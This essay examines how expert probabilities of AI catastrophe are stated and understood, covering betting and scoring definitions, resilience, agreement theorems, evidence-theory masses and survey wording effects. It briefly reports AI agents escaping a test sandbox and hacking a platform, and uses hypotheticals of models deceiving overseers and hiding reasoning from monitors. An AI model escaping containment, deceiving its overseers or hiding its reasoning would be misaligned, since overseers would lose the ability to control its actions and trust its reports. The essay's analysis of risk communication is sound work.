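# How well expert credences about AI risk can be communicated in writing

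## Credences, experts and what it means to communicate a judgement

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often summarise their view as a single probability, informally called P(doom), that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. These estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and some of the people who give them call them guesses. How well such a number, or the argument written around it, conveys an expert's judgement is a separate question from how large the risk is.

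In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war. People who attend such a meeting have usually already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to, so the median is a poor guide to what experts at large believe. The spread is more informative, because the respondents read much the same arguments and often know each other.

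Outside that group the range is wider. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (In the article itself, "zero concerns" refers to that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents.) Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is at the other end and puts the probability of extinction above 99%. In September, the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked him whether he had changed his estimate. Yampolskiy replied that the figure stands for the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, if anyone builds one. He said it was not a percentage in which each nine corresponds to something in a model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in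 *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list him at 99.9%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99%. The odds differ about tenfold, 999 to 1 against 9,999 to 1, but by his own account the difference is not meaningful.

### What a credence is

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined credences in terms of betting prices. As Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your credence in an event is *p* if *p* units is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1 against, would pay up to 25 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens, and would sell the same bet for anything above 25 cents.

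The definition has known problems. A person may refuse to bet, or may buy a bet at one price and sell it only at a higher one, because their belief is a range rather than a point. The event may also make the prize worthless. Hájek recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that a bet cannot measure a person's probability for something nobody could verify.

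Someone who bets that AI will end the world cannot collect if they win, so the economist Bryan Caplan has the optimist pay first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms Caplan agreed in 2017 with Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a second bet with the same end date, this time with Greg Colburn, for $250 up front against $500 later.

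An onlooker cannot infer a bettor's credence from the terms of a bet like this without knowing how much the bettor prefers money now to money later. If Colburn values them equally, he breaks even at a 50% credence that the world will end, since he gains $250 if it ends and loses $250 if it survives. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, so that $1.05 next year is worth $1 today, he breaks even at about 40%. At the same discount rate, the break-even credence for the 2017 bet, which had thirteen years to run, is about 6%. Accepting the 2017 bet therefore required far less pessimism than accepting Colburn's, although both double the optimist's money.

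Credence can also be defined through a penalty. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the outcome and returns a score. The best-known one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Say a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.25:

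- If it rains, she scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625.
- If it stays dry, she scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625.

If she believes the probability is 0.25, reporting 0.25 gives her an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. Reporting 0.10 would raise the expected penalty to 0.21, and reporting 0.50 would raise it to 0.25. Whatever the forecaster believes, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. On this definition, her credence is the number she would report if she wanted to minimise her expected penalty.

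### Why one outcome cannot check it

A price or a penalty shows what someone believes, but it is harder to find out whether the belief was a good one when the event can happen only once. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and survival would usually be weak evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose that humanity survives to 2100, and compare a forecaster who had put extinction by then at 1% with one who had put it at 25%. The first gave survival a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.75, a ratio of 1.32, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by only about 57 to 43. Survival would count heavily only against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of extinction, such as one at 99.9%, who had given survival a probability of 0.001. It would test Yampolskiy's claim only if someone had built a superintelligence.

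Repeated forecasts can show whether someone is well calibrated about ordinary events. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain on 400 days and it rains on about 100 of them, she is well calibrated. There is no such series for human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a good record on other questions cannot stand in for one. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the risk of any event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster get the better Brier score.

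That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would largely cancel out and some tens of thousands of forecasts would be enough. That is still more than a person is likely to make, so the point about rare events holds. Molly Hickman's reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, stresses that probabilities also let others track who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress. They do, but such a record can only show who foresees what AI systems will be able to do, not who is right about whether those systems will kill everyone.

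### Who counts as an expert

Most expert estimates come from three groups. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems. They are the respondents in the largest surveys, whose results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and study what could happen if that fails. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurately forecasting short-term questions, often about geopolitics. The term comes from the research of Philip Tetlock, who also helped organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tournament's median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

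Published lists of P(doom) are looser about whom they include. Grey and Segerie's list, compiled from secondary sources, includes the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% and Elon Musk at 10–30%. Even the most eminent scientists on the list disagree. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the same line of work, but the list has Hinton at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun below 0.01%, a gap of at least a thousandfold.

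Nobody has seen the event these people are estimating. An insurer can price a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. Astronomers can even estimate the risk of an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable reference class for extinction through AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

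Each group reasons about extinction from related knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know how present systems learn and fail, alignment researchers know the arguments about future ones, and superforecasters know how seldom dramatic predictions come true. Getting from that knowledge to a probability of extinction takes judgement, and much of that judgement may be tacit, meaning that the person who holds it cannot fully state its grounds. Hinton has given a range himself, but he told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that people who estimate such probabilities are making "a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling.

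### Three things "communicated" can mean

Suppose an alignment researcher has a credence of 25% in some claim about AI risk and writes an essay about it. The essay might communicate this judgement in three senses. A reader might learn the number and be able to report correctly what the researcher believes. She might also come to share the credence and be willing to bet at the same odds. Or she might become able to judge new cases as the researcher would, responding in much the same way to evidence the essay never mentions. An essay can do one of these without doing another.

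When a doctor gives a family a prognosis, the family may learn the doctor's judgement without coming to share it, and medical researchers have measured this difference. Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, asked doctors treating patients with severe brain injuries for each patient's chance of recovering to independence in about six months. They asked a family member for the same estimate, and also what the doctor would say. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, asked doctors and families in intensive care similar questions about one-year survival, just before and just after a meeting between them.

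| | Doctor's estimate | Family's guess at the doctor's estimate | Family's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiker and colleagues (means) | 33% | 42% | 54% |
| Vick and colleagues, before the meeting (medians) | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| Vick and colleagues, after the meeting (medians) | 60% | 70% | 89.5% |

The gap between the first two columns is misunderstanding, and the gap between the last two is disagreement. In the intensive-care study, the meeting reduced the misunderstanding. The typical family's error about the doctor's view fell from 22 percentage points to 15, though 42% of families were still off by at least 20 points. The families' own beliefs hardly changed.

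In the brain-injury study, relatives who were more hopeful than they thought the doctor was gave reasons such as faith in God, the patient's strength, and doctors' need to be cautious because they could not know the outcome. Some relatives may have misunderstood the doctor's view simply because they had not heard it, since the researchers did not record whether the doctor had discussed the prognosis before the survey. The researchers also did not establish whose predictions were more accurate, so the gap between the relatives' and doctors' beliefs does not by itself show how wrong the families were.

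Neither study asked about new cases, but the hospital example shows the difference between accepting an expert's estimate and being able to predict it. A relative who hears "33%", understands it and accepts it still cannot predict what the doctor would say about the patient in the next bed. She treats the doctor's probability as what philosophers call an expert probability, adopting whatever number the doctor gives, as most people do with a forecast of rain. This is sharing through deference, and it extends to the next patient only if the doctor supplies another number. An experienced nurse may be able to predict the doctor's estimate for each new patient while privately thinking the doctor too gloomy.

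The same separation appears in the dispute over AI. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what they were asked to do and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that the episode was further evidence for his claim, published in 2012, that AI would escape from any confinement. A reader who knew only their numbers might have guessed that neither man would change his mind, but could not have worked out from "near zero" that LeCun would blame the break-in on poor engineering, or what kind of incident, if any, would worry him.

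## What a single probability says and what it leaves out

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. In a post on X quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". The radio station Gaydio reported that he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, which might arise as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public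 Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement.

Hubinger's statement is precise by the standards of P(doom), since it specifies an event and a deadline, but it gives only a lower bound on his credence. Someone at 11% and someone at 90% could both truthfully write ">10%". Most readers will assume he meant a figure not far above 10%, and they are probably right, but they are relying on a convention rather than anything in the post.

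### What Hubinger's estimate refers to

What people call doom usually covers more than the death of every human. Axios lists Hubinger's figure with three others as if they expressed one position: Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Musk's "as high as 20%", and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly", which would presumably include a permanent dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people. One person could consistently hold both Hubinger's view and Amodei's. The question at the Summit on Existential Security was also broader than Hubinger's claim, because it included permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI.

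That question also covered the period up to 2100. To compare a ten-year figure with one for the rest of the century, a reader needs to know how the speaker spreads the risk over time. Hubinger's post is consistent with a constant rate, at which 10% a decade compounds to about 54% by 2100. It is also consistent with the danger being concentrated in the few years when AI systems first become able to improve themselves. If he expects those years to fall within the decade, his figure for the century might be barely higher than his figure for the decade.

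An unconditional credence depends partly on the speaker's guess about how governments and companies will act, including how they will react to warnings like Hubinger's. Two researchers might both arrive at 11%. One thinks there is an even chance that governments will force a slowdown, and puts the risk at 2% if they do and 20% if they do not. The other thinks a slowdown would make no difference. A legislator deciding how to vote on a slowdown needs to know which researcher she is listening to, and she can't tell from the 11% alone.

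Axios quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. This forecast is conditional, so readers can't learn from it how likely he thinks people are to do that.

People who repeat a probability can also add conditions to it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than", and its summary gave the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". The sentence that Outlook India quotes has no such condition. A reader who sees the condition could accept the 10%, assume that proper safeguards are on the way, and not worry. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than" but, read literally, gives the chance that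 AI will be able to kill everyone, not the chance that it will. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones was already citing Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences

Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which separates his view from Anthropic's, but a reader still does not know how far he had adjusted that view towards other people's. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, while their all-things-considered credence also takes others' opinions into account. For example, a researcher might have an independent impression of 40%, notice that several colleagues she respects are near 5%, and settle on an all-things-considered credence of 15%.

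She could honestly give either figure as her P(doom). She should use the 15% to bet or choose a career, but someone who wants to know how strong the arguments look to a person who has studied them should ask for the 40%. A reader who takes her 15% and also consults the colleagues will count their scepticism twice, which is a problem for any rule for averaging experts. The double counting can be serious in a small field, where ten researchers who each report an all-things-considered credence may cluster around one number because nine of them have deferred to the tenth.

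Hubinger has also explained his reasons at length in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call between what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, but he would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future systems, though. The essay distinguishes the easy case, in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect, from harder ones. Someone who saw only ">10%" in a headline would be unlikely to guess that Hubinger thinks so well of today's models.

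### Objections to P(doom), and the case for rough numbers

Yudkowsky, the pessimist in Caplan's 2017 bet, dislikes the term P(doom) too. He has objected that a useful figure would be conditional on what people do, and that two people with the same figure may expect AI to develop in completely different ways. He also thinks that most people have too little training in calibration to give a meaningful answer, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number can damage the thinking behind it. In his view, people mostly use the figure as a badge, like a star sign. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he had advised against getting numerical probabilities from procedures that involve no numbers.

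Two people can arrive at the same figure from very different data, as happens with averages. If one person averages 7, 7 and 7 and another averages 1 and 13, both will report 7. Neither learns much about the other's data from that number, but both may think they agree.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would probably reveal more than a single probability does about how they expect things to go wrong. Others in the field have pointed out problems with this question. It is unclear whether the policy should be a treaty, a national law or a decision by one lab. Several measures might also be enough together when none is enough alone. And since no policy brings the risk to zero, people would still have to choose a probability of extinction that they consider low enough.

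The usual defence of rough numbers is that words are worse. In the week of Hubinger's post, Christiano wrote that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. One reader could take "meaningful" to be 2% and another 40%. American intelligence analysts had this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

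Numbers can also contradict each other, which lets a reader catch a mistake. Someone who puts an AI takeover by 2036 at 5%, and extinction through an AI takeover by 2036 at 10%, has made an error, because the second event requires the first. A reader could not catch that error if the two chances were described only as "meaningful" and "serious". Precision also has some measurable value. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts to coarser categories, including the verbal grades recommended for intelligence analysts, made them less accurate. The researchers could check those forecasts against what happened, so the result does not show that anyone can tell a 10% chance of extinction from a 15% one.

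Several of Yudkowsky's objections apply to "meaningful risk" as much as to 10%. The phrase doesn't state what the risk is conditional on either, and people who agree on it may be imagining equally different things. Numbers at least give them a chance to discover that they disagree. His other objections, that numbers distort people's thinking and serve as badges, apply specifically to numbers, but they are guesses about psychology.

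### Resilience

Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A figure for an aircraft would normally rest on a great deal of testing, but a bare "10%" looks the same whether there is a lot of evidence behind it or very little. It leaves out resilience, which is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence.

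Two experts might each put the chance that a safety method fails on its next trial at 20%, even though one is new to the method and the other has watched it many times. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a failure rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). An expert with this distribution is treated roughly as though they had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. Their credence that the next trial fails is the mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new failure adds 1 to *a*, and each new success adds 1 to *b*.

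| | Newcomer, Beta(1, 4) | Veteran, Beta(20, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the next trial fails | 1/5 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| After one failure | 2/6 = 33% | 21/101 = 21% |
| After one success instead | 1/6 = 17% | 20/101 = 20% |
| After ten failures in a row | 11/15 = 73% | 30/110 = 27% |
| Middle 90% of the distribution at the start | 1% to 53% | 14% to 27% |

The two experts would accept the same bets on a single trial, but they disagree about a pair of trials. The newcomer's credence that the method fails twice in a row is 0.20 × 0.33, or 6.7%, and the veteran's is 0.20 × 0.21, or 4.2%. The newcomer also has good reason to run a few more trials before relying on the method. The veteran has much less reason to do so, because hardly any result would change her mind.

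The idea goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence bearing on it. In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced resilience, which he called "resiliency" and measured by how far a probability could shift when its holder takes other statements from a specified set to be true.

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biosecurity, argues that people who feel unsure of an estimate should still give their best guess as precisely as they can, and state separately how much they expect it to change with more evidence or thought. People tend instead to round the estimate or replace it with a vague word. Rounding loses information without conveying the uncertainty, since either the newcomer or the veteran could say "about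 20%".

Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction by running repeated trials, but an expert can still say what evidence would change her credence. She might write that she puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20%, and that she would raise it to 35% if the next generation of models learned to hide its reasoning from monitors and lower it to 15% if it did not. Her present credence has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so she must see a 25% chance that the models will learn to hide their reasoning (0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20).

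A resilient credence is not necessarily a good one, though. It may stay the same because its holder has seen a hundred trials or because its holder is stubborn, and a reader who knows only that it never changes cannot tell which.

### When exchanged credences carry no evidence

Two people can also tell each other their exact credences and pass on none of the evidence behind them. For example, Ann sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and each gives a credence that the two coins match. Whether Ann sees heads or tails, Bob's coin has a 50% chance of matching hers, and the same is true for Bob. Both say 50% whatever they see, so neither learns anything from the other's credence. If they told each other "heads" or "tails" instead, they would know at once whether the coins match.

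Two researchers can give the same probability of an AI safety failure while holding different evidence. Suppose exactly one of two safety methods works, and a company will use one of them. One researcher knows which method works but not which one the company will use. Another knows the company's choice but not whether that method works. Both put the chance of failure at 50%. If they exchange only that number, they may conclude that they agree and have nothing more to find out, even though sharing what they know would tell them whether the company's method will fail.

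Though it looks odd, this is consistent with a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The theorem concerns two people with a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities before either gets any private evidence. Both update by the rules of probability, and each knows what evidence the other might have received in each possible situation. Their credences in some claim are also common knowledge, meaning that each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that under these conditions the two credences must be equal. Ann and Bob meet the conditions once they have spoken, and their credences are equal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have used everything they know between them.

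In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two such people could reach agreement. They kept the common prior and ideal updating, and assumed that each person's evidence could take only finitely many forms. The two people take turns announcing their credences, each updating on what the other has just said, and their credences become equal after finitely many rounds.

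A small example shows how much probabilities can sometimes convey on their own. Someone draws a whole number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Bob each judge the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The number is 1.

1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. From Ann's answer he can tell that it is not 7, 8 or 9, which he knew already, so he says 1/2.
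3. Ann can now tell that Bob's group is 1–4, since otherwise he would have said 0. This adds nothing to what she knows, and she says 1/3 again.
4. Bob reasons that if Ann's group had been 4–6, his own answer would have shown her that the number was 4, and she would have said 1. So her group is 1–3, and he moves to 1/3.

Ann gave the same answer twice, and the second time it changed Bob's mind. They ended up with the answer they would have reached by pooling everything they knew. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis pointed out that this does not always happen, and it does not happen with the two coins.

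The coin example depends on the coins being perfectly fair. If each landed heads 51% of the time, Ann would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, and Bob could work out how her coin landed from her answer. But he could do this only if she didn't round and he knew exactly how her evidence determined her number.

No expert on AI risk knows enough about another's evidence to meet Aumann's conditions, and they may well not share a prior. Hinton and LeCun have both made their views public, and their figures are still far apart. Their credences would be equal if they met all of the conditions, so at least one must fail, and there is no guarantee that exchanging numbers would make their credences converge, however long they continued.

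### Belief and plausibility

A different remedy is to ask each expert for more than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two. Lohn borrows two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is 1 minus the Belief that the claim is false. The gap between them is due to ignorance, and without ignorance both equal the probability.

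Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or about 17%, because only one face definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%, because the three hidden faces might have stars too. If you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen, you will put the probability at 1/3. Lohn writes the judgement as three masses that add up to 1, with 1/6 for the claim, 2/6 against it and 3/6 for ignorance.

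In a hypothetical audit, an auditor tests 100 versions of a model to see whether they deceive their overseers. She catches 5 doing it and clears 55, and her tests on the other 40 are inconclusive. The company then releases one of the 100, chosen at random. The claim that the released model deceives its overseers has a mass of 0.05 in favor, 0.55 against and 0.40 assigned to ignorance. Its Belief is 0.05, and its Plausibility is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

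Lohn's formula converts these masses to a probability by dividing the mass for the claim by the sum of the masses for and against it, which gives 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. This assumes that the 40 inconclusive models are like the 60 that the auditor could classify, which a reader given only the 8% can't see. The assumption may be wrong, because a model that is good at deception may be especially likely to leave a test inconclusive. If half of the 40 are deceptive, the chance is 25%, and if all of them are, it is 45%.

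Lohn applies the same analysis to a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics' masses might have been 0.0005 for, 0.4995 against and 0.5 for ignorance, and the concerned group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but differed over the evidence against it and over how much they did not know. The two probabilities alone cannot rule this out, though it was probably not the case. In a related study, the concerned group were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics by how slowly sweeping changes tend to come.

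The combined judgement of two experts depends heavily on whether the remainder of each expert's probability represents ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and their evidence is independent. If the remainder is ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If it is evidence against catastrophe, Lohn gets 3% or 4%, depending on how one treats the conflict between them.

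Nobody can count human extinctions as the auditor could count models, so Lohn concedes that experts would have to judge the masses much as they now judge probabilities, possibly less accurately because they have had less practice. He also concedes that combining several experts' masses can give paradoxical results. Lohn recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

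### Must a credence be a single number?

If the auditor's evidence fits anything from 5% to 45%, one view is that her credence should be that whole range. (Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, but they are in this example.) The philosopher Adam Elga argued against such ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He objected that there is no satisfactory account of how a person with a range should act.

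Elga imagines that someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, and you learn nothing about H in between. The table shows his bets, followed by a version with different stakes.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking if your credence in H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 0.6 |
| Elga's Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 0.4 |
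| Bet A, new stakes | lose $30 | win $10 | below 0.25 |
| Bet B, new stakes | win $35 | lose $5 | above 0.125 |

Anyone who takes both of Elga's bets gains $5 whatever happens. A person with a single credence will always want at least one of them, because Bet A looks good at any credence below 0.6 and Bet B at any credence above 0.4. For someone whose credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A looks good at the low end and bad at the high end, and Bet B is the reverse. On a natural rule for ranges, she may turn down any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, so she may turn down both and give up a certain $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational.

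The auditor's range is 0.05 to 0.45, so she would take Bet A at the original stakes, where it is worth taking at any probability up to 0.6. But the argument still applies to her at the new stakes, where Bet A is worth taking only below 0.25 and Bet B only above 0.125. Both thresholds fall inside her range, so she may turn down both bets, even though together they would again have paid a certain $5.

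She could answer that she sees both bets coming and will plan to take them as a pair. Elga rejects such answers because, by the time she considers Bet B, her choice about Bet A is in the past and does not affect what she can win or lose on Bet B. He sees no reason why she should have to accept a bet that she could have refused if it had come alone. Defenders of ranges reply that a reasonable person can judge the two choices as one sequence and stick to her plan. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough.

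For someone writing down a judgement, a simpler reply is that the masses can describe her evidence without being the credence she acts on. The auditor might decide she would bet at 20%, which amounts to guessing that 15 of the 40 inconclusive models are deceptive. At 20% she would take both bets at the new stakes and collect her $5. She can still report the masses of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 alongside the 20%, so that a colleague who thinks 30 of the 40 are deceptive can work out a credence of 35% from the same tests.

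## How the wording of a question changes the number

An expert who has a definite credence should give the same number in answer to two questions with the same meaning. Researchers who have asked the public and AI experts such pairs of questions have often got very different answers, which suggests that many people don't have a number in mind until someone asks for one.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

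The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found the largest known effect of question wording. In the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction through AI.

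The researchers then gave the same members of the public a different form. It listed about ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for human extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction through AI was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

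The form changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The examples clearly mattered, judging by a follow-up that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger thought that these people might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they meant only that the risk was very low, "1 in 15 million" is closer to a verbal description than to a measurement, and perhaps "5%" was too.

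The lower figure, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, seems too low to treat as the considered one, even though people gave it after seeing some real probabilities. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million is over a thousand times lower than 1 in 13,000, and the mammal rate doesn't include the risks from nuclear weapons or AI.

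Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. He said nobody yet knew whether such comparisons improve forecasts on average.

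As of that interview, in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected the wording to affect both groups less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems likely, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction through AI fell only a thousandfold, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

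### Tasks and occupations

The best evidence about experts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Their answers date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 survey were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026.

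Grace and her colleagues deliberately asked about the same subject in several ways. In one question, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they asked the same about every occupation. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

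| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The wording around the two questions differed as well. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

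A second comparison is cleaner because the event stays the same. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave years, such as the year by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%. The other half saw fixed years and gave probabilities, such as the chance that it would happen within 20 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, but the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, had already noted that respondents did not treat the two versions as equivalent.

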